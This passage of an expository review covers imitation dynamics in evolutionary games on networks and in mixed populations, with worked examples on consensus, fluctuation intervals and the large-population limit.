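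Agents with many links also tend to spread a new strategy more widely. In a variant of the model, one agent adopts a new strategy whose payoff fades with time, like a fad, and agents can return to their old strategy when it would give a higher payoff. Griffin and colleagues tried every agent as the starting agent in 20 random networks of 100 agents, in which a few agents had many links and most had few. The starting agent's number of links explained 48% of the variation in how widely the fad spread.

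### Predicting consensus from the start

The theorem requires the leader to stay in the lead, which is hard to know in advance. Griffin and colleagues give a test that uses only the starting strategies. When the would-be leaders share one strategy, one can calculate the least they could ever earn and the most anyone else could, because nobody's strategy can leave the initial range. If the first number is larger, the leaders can never fall behind.

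Their example is a stag hunt, a coordination game, on the karate club network. In the printed payoff matrix a match on either strategy pays 2 and a mismatch costs 1. Members 1 and 34 start with pure A, and everyone else uses A with probability at least a. The calculation goes as follows:

- The leaders' payoff per link is lowest when a neighbour uses A with probability a. It is then 2a − (1 − a) = 3a − 1, so each leader earns at least 16(3a − 1).
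- Nobody else has more than 12 links, and no link pays more than 2, so nobody else earns more than 24.
- The leaders stay ahead if 16(3a − 1) > 24, which means a > 5/6.

Every other member must also have a neighbour who earns more, or it would become a leader itself. Three members are linked to neither 1 nor 34, but each has a neighbour with twice as many links. When a > 5/6, every link yields a payoff between about 1.17 and 2, so that neighbour always earns more. All 34 members therefore converge to A.

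One line of the paper's calculation uses a payoff of 1 for a match on B, although the printed matrix has 2. The bound of 5/6 is correct for both values, because a match on A has a payoff of 2 either way and no link can yield more. The discrepancy matters when members 1 and 34 start with B. The printed matrix is symmetric in the two strategies, so the others must then use A with probability below 1/6. The paper gives a much looser limit of (2 + √19)/15, or about 0.42. That figure relies on the payoff of 1 and underestimates what the other members could earn. Even with a payoff of 1, the test gives a limit of only 1/8.

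Consensus is possible from many starting points that fail the test. In one run, members 1 and 34 started with A, the others started with random strategies, and everyone converged to A. But in one run where those two started with B and the others again started at random, the network settled without consensus.

### Does gradual copying always settle?

Griffin and colleagues made two conjectures about what happens when the theorem doesn't apply:

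- **Weak convergence:** if the set of leaders eventually stops changing and the learning rate α is small enough, all strategies converge to fixed values within the convex hull of the leaders' strategies.
- **Strong convergence:** for every payoff matrix, there is some learning rate below which the strategies always converge, whatever the leaders do.

They had found no simulation that failed to converge, including those of rock-paper-scissors. To prove convergence, they suggested treating copying as descent on an energy function, which adds up the squared gaps between agents and the neighbours they copy. If α is small, each step should lower this energy. But the weights can jump when one neighbour's earnings overtake another's, and the energy function then has no well-defined slope.

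Neither conjecture seems to have been proved or disproved in print. *Generalized Hamiltonian Dynamics and Chaos in Evolutionary Games on Networks* (Griffin, Semonsen and Belmonte, 2020) turns to a different rule, a version of the replicator equation for networks. But those jumps in the weights make both conjectures false as worded, as a network of 23 agents shows.

Let each agent earn 3 from a neighbour that plays the other strategy and 1 from a neighbour that plays the same one. Ten agents, all neighbours of one another, play A, and another ten such agents play B. Agent a also plays A and has two neighbours in the A group, while agent b plays B and has two neighbours in the B group. The last agent, f, has only a and b as neighbours, and it uses A with probability x. The payoffs are:

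| Agent | Earns |
|---|---|
| Members of the two groups | at least 9 |
| a | 5 − 2x |
| b | 3 + 2x |
| f | 4 |

The group members earn far more than anyone else and never change strategy. When x is below ½, a earns more than f and b earns less, so f moves towards A. When x is above ½, b earns more than f, so f moves towards B. Each step carries f past the midpoint, so with α = 0.1, x ends up alternating between about 0.474 and 0.526.

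Agents a and b also move slightly, since each copies f when f earns more. But their neighbours in the groups earn much more, which keeps a and b within about 0.001 of their original strategies. The leaders are always the same four group members, so the condition in the weak conjecture holds. The width of f's swing is about α/(2 − α), so lowering the learning rate α narrows the swing but never stops it.

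The example depends on a and b overtaking f at exactly the same value of x. If a mismatch paid 2.9 instead of 3, both would earn more than f in a narrow band around ½. The weights would then change continuously, and x would settle at ½ for any α below 0.1. The strong conjecture could still be true for most payoff matrices. It could also be true for all of them in a looser form, where strategies need only end up close to fixed values, and closer for smaller α.

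### When agents can change their links

Agents who can choose their neighbours as well as their strategies tend to sort themselves into groups. In another version of the model by Griffin and colleagues, agents copy for a fixed number of rounds and then reconsider their links. Either agent can cut a link that doesn't benefit it, but a new link forms only if both gain.

If all four payoffs are positive, every link benefits both agents, so the network becomes complete. In a zero-sum game, one agent's gain is the other's loss, so all links disappear at the first opportunity.

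In a prisoner's dilemma, defectors want links to cooperators, who want to avoid them. With R = 8, S = −4, T = 10 and P = 2, a full cooperator gains from a link only if the other agent cooperates more than a third of the time. Griffin and colleagues show that if strategies and links both settle, the network consists of separate cliques. The members of a clique are all linked to each other and use the same strategy, but different cliques can cooperate to different degrees.

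The proof is by contradiction. Suppose strategies have settled, but the most cooperative agent in a connected group, A, has a less cooperative neighbour, B. Any other neighbour of A would also accept a link with B, because it cooperates no more than A does and so has no more to lose. B would accept too, since it earns more than A against anyone. B therefore has all of A's links and earns more from each. A must then still be copying B, which contradicts the assumption, so the whole group must use one strategy. Any two members without a link would then gain from adding one, just as linked members gain from theirs.

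The theorem assumes that both processes eventually stop changing, which Griffin and colleagues did not prove. In their example, members of the karate club network played with the payoffs above and reconsidered their links every 25 rounds. The network split into two parts, then merged into one complete network, which guarantees consensus.

Other rules for changing links can produce hierarchies instead of cliques of equals. In *Cooperation and emergence of role differentiation in the dynamics of social networks*, Eguíluz, San Miguel and colleagues (2007) simulated a prisoner's dilemma in which links and actions evolved together. A few high earners became leaders whom much of the population imitated, and these leaders kept cooperation high. A disturbance to a leader could cascade through the whole network.

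### Links that change much faster than strategies

In a model called active linking, links form and break at rates that depend on the strategies of the two players they connect. If links change much faster than strategies, players of any two given strategies are linked for a steady fraction of the time. *Co-evolution of strategy and structure in complex networks with dynamical linking* shows that one can then multiply each payoff by the matching fraction and treat the population as well-mixed, which simplifies the mathematics.

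This rescaling can change the type of game. For example, a prisoner's dilemma with R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1 becomes a coordination game if two cooperators are in contact 90% of the time, two defectors 50%, and a mixed pair 30%. The effective payoffs are then R = 2.7, S = 0, T = 1.5 and P = 0.5. The review *Coevolutionary games* (2009) reports the same change from prisoner's dilemma to coordination game, and also that snowdrift can become a harmony game, in which cooperating is best whatever the other player does.

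Russell, Nugent and Bara (2026), in *Mean-field imitation dynamics on fast assortative networks*, combine fast links with gradual copying. Each agent has a level of cooperation x between 0 and 1. Per unit of contact with a neighbour, it pays a cost cx and gives the neighbour a benefit bx. The strength of the link between agents i and j is always

$$a_{ij} = \frac{x_i + x_j}{2},$$

so two full cooperators have a link of strength 1, a cooperator and a defector have one of strength ½, and two defectors have none. Russell and colleagues call such a network assortative because cooperators interact mostly with other cooperators.

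Strategies change continuously according to

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \frac{1}{k_i}\sum_j p_{ij}\,a_{ij}\,(x_j - x_i), \qquad p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\pi_j-\pi_i)}},$$

where $k_i$ is the total strength of agent i's links and π stands for earnings. The second formula is the Fermi rule. The parameter β controls how strongly agents respond to differences in earnings. They move faster towards neighbours that earn more, but they also move a little towards those that earn less.

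Russell and colleagues then take the mean-field limit, in which the number of agents goes to infinity. They prove that the distribution of cooperation levels collapses to a single point, so the population always reaches consensus. The proof again relies on the shrinking range of strategies. Because $p_{ij}$ never falls below some positive number $p_{\min}$, the least and most cooperative agents always move towards the rest, and the width of the range shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-p_{\min}t/2}$. In the model of Griffin and colleagues, two leaders can hold different strategies forever because neither copies anyone who earns less, but this cannot happen under the Fermi rule.

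The population also collapses to a single strategy on a complete network with fixed links, but usually at a lower level of cooperation. There everyone receives the same benefits, and the agents that cooperate less pay less, so they always earn more. With assortative links, cooperating also brings stronger links. If m is the average level of cooperation, agent j's lead over agent i is proportional to

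$$(x_j - x_i)\,\bigl[(b-c)\,m - c\,(x_i+x_j)\bigr].$$

The more cooperative of the two earns more when the term in square brackets is positive. If everyone is close to the same level, $x_i + x_j$ is about 2m, and the condition becomes b > 3c.

The same threshold appears when a share w of the population starts as full cooperators and the rest as full defectors. The cooperators initially earn more if w > c/(b − c). Russell and colleagues prove that average cooperation never falls if b ≥ 3c and w lies between c/(b − c) and 1 − c/(b − c). When b = 5c, that range runs from a quarter to three quarters, so the result holds even for some populations where cooperators start in the minority. If w lies strictly inside the limits, the final level of cooperation rises with β and approaches full cooperation when β is very large.

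Assortative links help cooperation even if agents ignore earnings altogether. When β = 0 the population ends up at

$$\sqrt{\frac{w(1+w)}{2}},$$

which is about 0.61 if half the agents start as cooperators. On a complete network it would end up at 0.5. Defectors have weak links to one another, so most of the influence on them comes from cooperators, and they move more quickly than the cooperators do.

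### How noise can sustain cooperation

Without noise (random changes in strategy), the final strategy must lie within the range of initial strategies. If nobody starts above 0.6, the population can't reach 0.7, even if an agent at 0.7 would earn more than everyone else. Noise removes this limit by producing agents that are slightly more or less cooperative than any so far. If the more cooperative ones earn more, the others copy them.

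When Russell and colleagues add such noise, the population spreads out around a most common level of cooperation instead of collapsing to a point. In a simulation with b = 3, c = 1 and weak noise (a variance of 0.01 per unit of time), cooperators and defectors first merged into one group, which then drifted towards more cooperation. At or above the threshold b = 3c, the group centred near 0.8 whatever the value of β. On a complete network, the same noise left the population close to full defection, because less cooperative variants earn more there.

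Below the threshold, Russell and colleagues estimate that the centre of the group lies at about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\beta(3c-b)}}.$$

With b = 2 and c = 1, this gives 0.5 for β = 4 and 0.25 for β = 16. Agents cooperate less the more closely they attend to earnings. The estimate assumes a narrow, symmetrical group and becomes more accurate as β grows.

The evidence that weak noise sustains cooperation comes from these simulations and estimates. Russell and colleagues prove that a stationary distribution exists whenever the variance of the noise is above 4 per unit of time, 400 times the value in their simulations. Without the boundaries at 0 and 1, noise this strong would typically move an agent by more than the full width of the strategy range in one unit of time. The proofs that the distribution is unique and stable also require strong noise. For weaker noise, they have no proof that a stationary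 distribution exists, though their calculations still find one.

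## When does a population of imitators fluctuate for ever?

A well-mixed population of highest-earner imitators can fluctuate for ever only if at least one agent has an anticoordination payoff matrix. Fu and Ramazi proved that populations of coordination players, prisoner's dilemma players or both always settle, however much the players' payoffs differ. They studied finite populations with two strategies, in which agents of different types revise one at a time in random order.

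In the earlier examples with a single type of agent, the number of A-users fluctuated by at most one. With several types, it can vary widely, and a population starting from the same state can stop changing in one run and fluctuate for ever in another.

### Payoff lines

Call strategy A cooperation and strategy B defection, and let k be the number of cooperators among the n agents. As before, everyone also plays one round against itself. An agent of type i then earns

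$$C_i(k) = S_i\,n + (R_i - S_i)\,k \quad\text{or}\quad D_i(k) = P_i\,n + (T_i - P_i)\,k,$$

depending on whether it cooperates or defects. On a graph with k along the horizontal axis and earnings up the vertical axis, each type has two straight lines, one for cooperating and one for defecting.

A line is active only while at least one agent of that type uses that strategy. For example, if every type-2 agent defects, nobody earns the payoff on type 2's cooperation line, so there is nobody with that payoff to copy.

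The highest active line at the current k determines whether k next rises or falls. If it is a cooperation line, cooperation leads, and k rises by one when the next defector revises. If it is a defection line, defection leads, and k falls by one when the next cooperator revises. Agents that already use the leading strategy keep it.

The number of cooperators, k, doesn't by itself determine whether k rises or falls, because different groups of agents can produce the same k. With 20 cooperators, for example, k may rise if one of them belongs to a type that earns a lot from cooperating, and may fall if none of them does. The sizes of the types sometimes determine the direction, because a type with more than k members must include a defector and a type with more than n − k members must include a cooperator.

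### Where the population can rest

The population rests at k = 0 and k = n. Anywhere else, both strategies must share the top payoff, so an active cooperation line must cross an active defection line with no active line above them. Setting $C_i(k) = D_j(k)$ gives the crossing point:

$$k = \frac{n\,(P_j - S_i)}{(R_i - S_i) - (T_j - P_j)}.$$

The crossing must fall on a whole number between 1 and n − 1, because the horizontal axis counts cooperators. If another line passes above the crossing, nobody must be earning the payoff on that line, so all members of the line's type must use the other strategy. With m types, there are only m² crossings to check.

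### Fluctuation points and walls

Suppose instead that a crossing falls between two whole numbers, with the cooperation line higher on the left and the defection line higher on the right. If these are the highest active lines, k rises from the left and falls from the right, so it moves back and forth across the crossing. Fu and Ramazi call this a fluctuation point. Both lines must be able to be the highest active line in states one switch apart. If the lines cross the other way, k moves away from the crossing on both sides.

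The population may stay around a fluctuation point only for a while, because each switch changes who is cooperating. When the last cooperator of the leading type defects, that type's line is no longer active, and k may move away from the point.

Some fluctuation points always block k in one direction. A left wall is a pair of neighbouring values, a and a + 1, with a fluctuation point between them, such that k can never fall below a once it has been at a + 1 or higher. Similarly, a right wall at b − 1 and b keeps k from rising above b once it has been at b − 1 or lower.

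Whether a pair of values forms a left wall depends on how many agents could be cooperating during a breakthrough. To fall below a, the population must have defection leading at a + 1 and again at a. This rules out two groups of agents as the a remaining cooperators:

- agents whose cooperation line is at least as high as every defection line at a, because defection could not then lead at a;
- agents whose cooperation line is above every defection line at a + 1, because they would already have been cooperating there, and defection could not have led.

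Some order of turns makes *k* fall through if and only if at least *a* agents are left after these exclusions.

Fu and Ramazi give an example with types of 30, 30, 20 and 20 agents and a possible wall at 40 and 41. The first exclusion leaves types 3 and 4, which have exactly the 40 members needed for a breakthrough. But type 3's cooperation line is above every defection line at 41, so the second exclusion removes its 20 members. That leaves only 20 agents, so the wall holds.

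A fluctuation interval is the range of k within a fluctuation set, from its lowest value, a, to its highest, b. It always lies between a left wall and a right wall. Cooperation must lead at a, since otherwise the next cooperator to revise would take k below a. The population must also come down to a from a + 1, where defection leads, so a fluctuation point lies between a and a + 1. No order of turns can take k below a, because a random order would eventually contain that order and the population would leave a set that it can never leave. The same reasoning applies at b.

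The reverse also holds if no resting state lies between the walls and no narrower pair of walls lies inside them. The population then can't leave or come to rest, so it fluctuates for ever.

### One hundred agents

The main example of Fu and Ramazi has 100 agents of four types. Their payoff matrices give these lines:

| Type | Agents | Game | Cooperator earns | Defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
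| 1 | 13 | Anticoordination | 36.85 − 0.67k | 1.5k − 30 |
| 2 | 18 | Coordination | 6.8k − 512 | 2k − 130 |
| 3 | 5 | Anticoordination | 50 − 0.4k | 12.16 + 0.976k |
| 4 | 64 | Anticoordination | 95.635 − 1.25k | 2.495k − 130.9375 |

(The paper describes type 4 as the coordination type, but its matrices make it type 2. It also prints the lines rounded to one decimal place, which shifts some crossings.)

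Apart from full defection and full cooperation, three of the 16 crossings fall on whole numbers:

- **k = 15.** Type-1 cooperators and type-3 defectors both earn 26.8. A type-3 or type-4 cooperator would earn more, so the 15 cooperators must all be of types 1 and 2, with at least one of type 1.
- **k = 75.** Type-3 cooperators and type-2 defectors both earn 20, but the population can't rest here. There are 25 defectors and only 18 agents of type 2, and a defector of any other type earns more than 20.
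- **k = 90.** Type-2 cooperators and type-3 defectors both earn 100. A type-1 defector would earn 105, so all 13 type-1 agents must be cooperating, and at least one type-3 agent must be defecting.

If a state records how many agents of each type cooperate, the population has 103,740 possible states. Only 55 of them are resting states: 13 at k = 15, 40 at k = 90, and the two extremes.

The lower end of the fluctuation interval comes from type 4's cooperation line and type 3's defection line:

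$$95.635 - 1.25k = 12.16 + 0.976k \quad\Rightarrow\quad k = \frac{83.475}{2.226} = 37.5.$$

At k = 37, a type-4 cooperator earns 49.4 and a type-3 defector, the best-paid kind of defector, earns 48.3. At k = 38, the cooperator earns 48.1 and the defector earns 49.2. These values form a left wall because types 1, 2 and 3 have only 36 members in total, so any 37 cooperators include at least one of type 4. That cooperator earns more than any defector, so k can't fall to 36.

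The upper end comes from type 3's cooperation line and type 4's defection line:

$$50 - 0.4k = 2.495k - 130.9375 \quad\Rightarrow\quad k = \frac{180.9375}{2.895} = 62.5.$$

At k = 63, no cooperator can earn more than 24.8. Type-2 defectors earn less than that, but type-4 defectors earn 26.2 and those of types 1 and 3 earn over 60. At most 18 of the 37 defectors are of type 2, so the highest earner must be a defector and k can't rise to 64.

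No resting state lies between these walls, so the fluctuation interval runs from 37 to 63. One passage of the preprint by Fu and Ramazi gives the lower end as 27, and *Evolutionary Matrix-Game Dynamics Under Imitation in Heterogeneous Populations* repeats that figure, although both later derive 37. Type 3's two lines cross at 27.5, but that crossing is not a wall. Types 1 and 2 have 31 members, so all 27 cooperators can come from those types, and k can then fall further.

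### How the number of cooperators moves

The population has 37 or 38 cooperators most of the time, because at least one of the five type-3 agents is usually defecting. k can rise above 38 only when all five cooperate at once. If the 38 cooperators were a random draw from the population, this would happen about once in 150 draws.

When it does happen, the best-paid defectors are of type 1. Their line crosses type 4's cooperation line at 45.7, so k rises until it fluctuates between 45 and 46. Soon a type-3 agent is likely to get a turn while defectors earn the most. It defects and immediately earns more than anyone else, and k drops back to 37.

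The population can climb from 46 to 63 only if all 13 type-1 agents and all five type-3 agents are cooperating, which is much rarer. In a simulation of 100,000 steps, Fu and Ramazi found that k stayed at 37 or 38 most of the time. The full width of a fluctuation interval can therefore exaggerate how much a population usually changes. Aghaeeyan and Ramazi also prove that fluctuations in the share of cooperators vanish as the population grows, so wide swings are an effect of small populations.

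### The same start with different outcomes

Fu and Ramazi ran four simulations that differed only in the order in which agents took turns. All four started from the same state with 35 cooperators: all the agents of types 1 and 2, four of the five type-3 agents, and none of type 4. One run came to rest after 59 steps with 15 cooperators, while the other three entered the fluctuation set.

At the start, the only type-3 defector earns 46.3 and the highest-earning cooperators earn 36, so k falls. The outcome then depends mainly on whether any type-3 agent is still cooperating when k reaches 27.

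If one is, it earns 39.2 while type-3 defectors earn 38.5. The highest earner is then a cooperator, so the next defector to revise switches to cooperation. Of the 73 defectors, 64 are of type 4, so the new cooperator is probably one of them. If it is, it earns 60.6, far more than anyone else, and k rises to 37 and never falls below that again.

If all four type-3 cooperators have already defected, nothing stops the fall at 27. The remaining cooperators, all of types 1 and 2, earn much less than the type-3 defectors. They keep defecting one by one until k reaches 15, where the type-1 cooperators draw level and the population rests. (In very rare cases all the type-1 cooperators have gone by then, and everyone ends up defecting.)

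Eight agents switch as k falls from 35 to 27. The chance that they include all four type-3 cooperators is 1 in 748. The population occasionally gets another chance to settle while k moves back and forth between 27 and 28, which raises the overall chance of settling to about 1 in 700. The run that settled is therefore a possible but very rare outcome from this start when turns are random.

The payoff lines also show where other starts lead:

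| Cooperators at the start | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 0 | Rest at full defection |
| 1–36, including a type-4 agent | Fluctuation |
| 1–36, with no type-4 agent | Rest or fluctuation, depending on who cooperates and on the order of turns |
| 37–82 | Fluctuation |
| 83–90 | Fluctuation, rest at 90 or full cooperation, depending on who defects |
| 91–100 | Full cooperation |

Fu and Ramazi conclude that every start between 27 and 81 leads to fluctuation. This assumes that a population starting above 27 cannot fall below it, but their own run from 35 to 15 contradicts that assumption.

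### Which games can keep a population moving

The two walls together show why fluctuation requires anticoordination players. Take any fluctuation interval from a to b:

1. The left wall holds only if fewer than a agents could be cooperating during a breakthrough. More than n − a agents must therefore have a cooperation line at least as high as every defection line, either at a or at a + 1.
2. The right wall holds only if more than b agents have a defection line at least as high as every cooperation line, either at b or at b − 1.
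3. These two groups have more than n − a + b members in total. That is more than the whole population, so at least one agent belongs to both.

This agent does at least as well by cooperating as by defecting when k is low, and at least as well by defecting when k is high. It benefits from doing what most others don't, so its matrix is an anticoordination matrix.

A coordination player can't be in both groups because its advantage from cooperating, $C_i - D_i$, increases with k, with positive slope (R − T) + (P − S). A prisoner's dilemma player can't either, because it would earn more by defecting at every k. A population made up only of these two types therefore has no fluctuation interval and must settle. Fu and Ramazi note that the coordination players need only satisfy R + P > T + S, which also covers every opponent-coordinating agent.

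For coordination games, this goes further than the theorem about networks. In the earlier network of five agents, one agent switched for ever although everyone had a coordination matrix. Those five agents would settle in a well-mixed population, so the network caused the endless switching.

The result is also weaker in that it needs a random order of turns. Suppose nine prisoner's dilemma players have R = 2, S = 0, T = 6 and P = 1, and a tenth has R = 3, S = 2, T = 4 and P = 2.5. The tenth agent and one of the nine cooperate. With two cooperators, the tenth agent earns 22 and the defectors earn 20, so another agent starts to cooperate. With three, the tenth agent earns 23 and the defectors earn 25, so a cooperator defects. The number of cooperators alternates between two and three until the tenth agent gets a turn when there are three. It then defects and earns 28, and everyone else soon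 defects too.

If the order of turns is random, the tenth agent is sure to get that turn eventually. But if it gets turns only at k = 2, when it sees no reason to switch, the other nine will keep switching for ever. By contrast, a network of opponent-coordinating agents settles whatever the order of turns.

Prisoner's dilemma players can settle on full cooperation. For example, if 10 is added to each of the tenth agent's payoffs, its matrix is still a prisoner's dilemma, but while it cooperates it earns more than any of the other nine could earn by defecting, so they all copy it.

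Anticoordination players make fluctuation possible but don't guarantee it. Every anticoordination type has a pair of lines that cross in the direction fluctuation requires, but the crossing may fall on a whole number, or other lines may pass above it. In the 100-agent example, 82 agents have anticoordination matrices, yet the population can still rest at 0, 15, 90 or 100 cooperators.

### Why mixed resting states rarely last

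A mixed resting state is one in which both strategies are in use. Fu and Ramazi call a resting state stable if, after any one agent changes strategy, the population never gets more than one agent away from that state. They show that, with at least two types, mixed resting states are almost always unstable.

With only one type, mixed resting states can be stable. In the earlier population that settles at 50 cooperators, adding a 51st makes defection earn more than cooperation, so the number of cooperators returns to 50. Since all agents have the same payoffs, it doesn't matter which cooperator switches back.

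With several types, a single mistake can move the population from rest into fluctuation, depending on which defector switches next. Suppose the 100-agent population rests at k = 15, with ten type-1 and five type-2 cooperators, and one of them defects by mistake. The remaining type-1 cooperators now earn 27.5 and the type-3 defectors earn 25.8, so the next defector to revise switches, and k returns to 15. But 64 of the 86 defectors are type 4, so there is a 74% chance that the one who switches is type 4. That agent then earns 76.9 as a cooperator, which gives everyone else a reason to copy it, and k climbs to the fluctuation interval.

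The resting states at k = 90 are even more fragile because the lines cross the other way round. Adding one cooperator leads to full cooperation, and removing one drops the population into the fluctuation interval.

For a mixed resting state to be stable, every state that differs from it by one agent must also be a resting state. This would require the highest payoffs among cooperators and among defectors to be equal at three consecutive values of k, which is unlikely. Even then, if one agent changed strategy, the population would stay in the new state rather than return.

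Full defection and full cooperation are more likely to be stable. If every type has at least two members, full defection is stable when no cooperation line is above all the defection lines at k = 1, and full cooperation is stable when no defection line is above all the cooperation lines at k = n − 1. In the 100-agent example, full defection does not meet its condition, because a lone type-4 cooperator earns 94.4 and the best-paid defectors earn only 13.1. Full cooperation does, because a lone defector earns at most 118.5 while type-2 cooperators earn 161.2. It is the only stable state among the 55 resting states.

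### Adding best-responders

Mixed resting states remain fragile when some agents are best-responders. Le, Rajaee and Ramazi (2022), in *Heterogeneous Mixed Populations of Coordinating, Anticoordinating, and Imitating Individuals*, studied imitators together with conformists, who cooperate if enough others do, and nonconformists, who cooperate if few others do. A resting state is likely to be stable only if the imitators all use the same strategy.

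The order of turns can again determine whether the population settles or keeps fluctuating. In one of their examples, with 14 imitators, everyone starts by defecting. In some runs the population settles at 23 cooperators, made up of the imitators and nine nonconformists. This is just below the threshold of 23.5 at which a group of 15 conformists would start cooperating. In other runs the number of cooperators passes that threshold early on, and the conformists start cooperating. The population then fluctuates between 26 and 27 cooperators for ever.

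A mixed population may also have no resting state, as Le and colleagues show with an example of 68 agents. This can't happen with imitators alone, because every consensus among them is a resting state.

Conformists and nonconformists can also keep each other switching without any imitators, as in the earlier pair of best-responders. In a larger example in *Characterizing Oscillations in Heterogeneous Populations of Coordinators and Anticoordinators* (2022), nonconformists who switch to A lead some conformists to switch too. A then becomes too common for the nonconformists, and they switch back to B.

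### More strategies and restricted views

The method depends on having only two strategies. The number of cooperators then gives the population's position on a line, and to get from 40 cooperators to 20 it has to pass through every number in between, so two walls are enough to trap it. With three strategies, describing how many agents use each one takes two numbers, so the population moves on a plane and may be able to go around a wall.

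The settling theorem also assumes that everyone sees the same top earner. It no longer holds on a network, where one part of the population can move towards cooperation while another moves away from it. On a lattice, even prisoner's dilemma players can cycle for ever. *Evolutionary Matrix-Game Dynamics Under Imitation in Heterogeneous Populations* leaves both extensions to future work, along with games in which payoffs don't change linearly with the number of cooperators.

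## Do the fluctuations survive as the population grows?

In a large well-mixed population with two strategies, the share of agents using each strategy stays almost constant nearly all the time, even if individual agents never stop switching. Aghaeeyan and Ramazi proved this in 2026 for agents who copy the highest earner, under two assumptions about payoffs.

Direct calculation shows that the simplest fluctuations shrink as the population grows. In the differing game, where an agent earns 1 from each opponent on the other strategy, five agents alternate between 2 and 3 users of A, a swing of 20 percentage points. A population of 101 agents alternates between 50 and 51, a swing of about one point. The 100-agent example is harder to settle, because its number of cooperators ranges from 37 to 63, and a population a thousand times as large might also swing by about a quarter of its members.

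### Why an ordinary equation fails

Aghaeeyan and Ramazi let the population grow while keeping each type's share fixed. Type i makes up a fraction $\rho_i$ of the N agents, and $x_i$ is the fraction of the population that is of type i and uses A. The $x_i$ add up to x, the overall share of A. One randomly chosen agent revises at a time. If N revisions count as one unit of time, each agent revises once per unit on average.

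While A earns the top payoff, every agent that revises chooses A. A revising agent is a type-i B-user with probability $\rho_i - x_i$, so $x_i$ rises at that rate on average. While B earns the top payoff, $x_i$ falls at rate $x_i$ on average. Summing over types gives x an average velocity of 1 − x when A earns the top payoff and −x when B does.

Each turn changes x by at most 1/N, and in a large population the randomness in who gets the next turn averages out. x would normally then follow an ordinary differential equation with these velocities, but the velocity jumps where the top payoffs of A and B cross. In the differing game, it is close to +½ just below x = ½ and close to −½ just above. The equation needs a single velocity at x = ½. If that velocity is +½, as it is when agents choose A in a tie, x can't stay at ½, but it can't move up either because the velocity above ½ is negative, so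 the equation has no solution beyond this point.

Aghaeeyan and Ramazi therefore use a differential inclusion, which gives each point a set of allowed velocities:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} \in \begin{cases} \{1-x\} & \text{if the top payoff from A is higher,}\\ \{-x\} & \text{if the top payoff from B is higher,}\\ [-x,\;1-x] & \text{if the two are equal.} \end{cases}$$

The top payoffs here are taken over all types, which is correct as long as every type has users of both strategies. If some type uses only one strategy, the full model allows any mixture of the two motions.

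The interval in the last line represents rapid alternation. If A leads for a fraction λ of the turns, the average velocity is λ(1 − x) + (1 − λ)(−x) = λ − x. This is zero when λ = x, so a population can stay near a crossing if A leads for a fraction x of the turns.

### Why every path comes to rest

The crossings divide the line from 0 to 1 into intervals in which one strategy leads throughout. Inside an interval, x moves steadily towards 1 or 0. It reaches the next crossing in a finite time, or approaches a consensus if no crossing is in the way.

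If A leads below a crossing and B leads above it, x moves toward the crossing from either side and stays there. If B leads below and A leads above, the crossing is unstable. A path that starts exactly there may stay or leave in either direction, but one that leaves goes to the next stable point. No path can cycle, because it would have to pass through the same points in both directions, and x can move in only one direction within each interval.

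The main example of Aghaeeyan and Ramazi has six types, with crossings at 0.018, 0.509 and 0.656:

| Share of A | Leading strategy | Where the share goes |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 0.018 | B | Down to 0 |
| Between 0.018 and 0.509 | A | Up to 0.509 |
| Between 0.509 and 0.656 | B | Down to 0.509 |
| Between 0.656 and 1 | A | Up to 1 |

The equilibria are the three crossings, at 0.018, 0.509 and 0.656, and the two ends, at 0 and 1. Those at 0.018 and 0.656 are unstable. The population has reached consensus at 0 and 1, but at 0.509 the two strategies coexist because A-users of type 1 and B-users of type 4 both earn the highest payoff.

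When the strategies coexist, about 50.9% of each type's members use A, because all imitators copy the same leading strategy whatever their own payoffs. The agents also keep switching. A leads for 50.9% of the turns, and 49.1% of the agents who revise during those turns are B-users, who switch to A. Including the switches from A to B when B leads, about half of all turns produce a switch. The switches in the two directions cancel out, so the share of A-users stays steady.

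### From the limit back to finite populations

To connect the inclusion to real populations, Aghaeeyan and Ramazi apply a general theorem by Grégory Roth and William Sandholm (2013). It has two consequences:

- Over any fixed stretch of time, a large enough population is very likely to stay close to some solution of the inclusion.
- In the long run, the proportion of time that the population spends near the equilibria approaches 1 as N grows.

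From the long-run result, Aghaeeyan and Ramazi conclude that the amplitude of fluctuations in the share of A goes to zero with probability one.

They also simulated the six-type population with 40, 80, 160 and 320 agents, starting with 35% on A. They ran each size 100 times for 50N turns and recorded the lowest and highest shares of A during the last 5N turns. The two values moved closer together, and closer to 0.509, as N grew. The gap also narrowed in a second example, with ten types and between 131 and 1,048 agents.

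However, the printed payoffs imply that neither of these populations can fluctuate forever, whatever its size. In the six-type example, only type 4, an eighth of the population, has an anticoordination matrix. Near 0.509, only type-4 B-users can earn more than the best-paid A-users. If all the type-4 agents happen to use A at the same time, the highest earner is an A-user from then on and the population reaches consensus.

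A population of 40 has only five type-4 agents. If the A-users are a random draw from the population, they include all five about once in 32 draws. Given the payoffs, a population of this size should take several hundred turns on average to reach consensus. Each run had 2,000 turns, so most of the smallest populations should have reached consensus before the recorded stretch began. With 320 agents, all 40 type-4 agents would have to use A at once, which happens about once in 8 trillion draws.

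The coexistence at 0.509 is thus metastable. It is temporary in any finite population, but with a few hundred agents it already lasts far longer than any simulation. The gap probably narrows both because escapes to consensus become rarer and because the fluctuations shrink.

The ten-type example has no anticoordination players, so the result in *Evolutionary Matrix-Game Dynamics Under Imitation in Heterogeneous Populations* means it must settle too. Its payoffs give a stable crossing at 0.682, where the top-earning B-users belong to a type with only 4 of the 131 agents. About one-fifth of the time, all four use A at once, and the share of A-users then drifts up towards another crossing at 0.736. With 1,048 agents, this type has 32 members, and the chance that they all use A at once falls to about 1 in 260,000.

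These examples are good evidence that a large population follows the inclusion for a long time. They are less informative about the long-run theorem, because both populations eventually reach consensus at every size, so their long-run distribution contains only the two consensus states.

### Which populations the theorem covers

Assumption 1 is that no two types have the same payoff functions, that only one type's payoff from A and one type's payoff from B meet at any point, and that the two payoffs cross there instead of just touching. This is a mild condition because a tiny change in the payoffs is usually enough to satisfy it.

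Assumption 2 is more restrictive. When everyone uses A, the highest payoff that any type gets from A must exceed the highest that any type would get from B. When everyone uses B, the reverse must hold. In terms of the payoff matrices, the largest R must exceed the largest T, and the largest P must exceed the largest S. Whole classes of population fail this test:

| All agents play | Largest R exceeds largest T? | Largest P exceeds largest S? | Covered? |
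|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination games | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prisoner's dilemmas | No | Yes | No |
| Anticoordination games | No | No | No |

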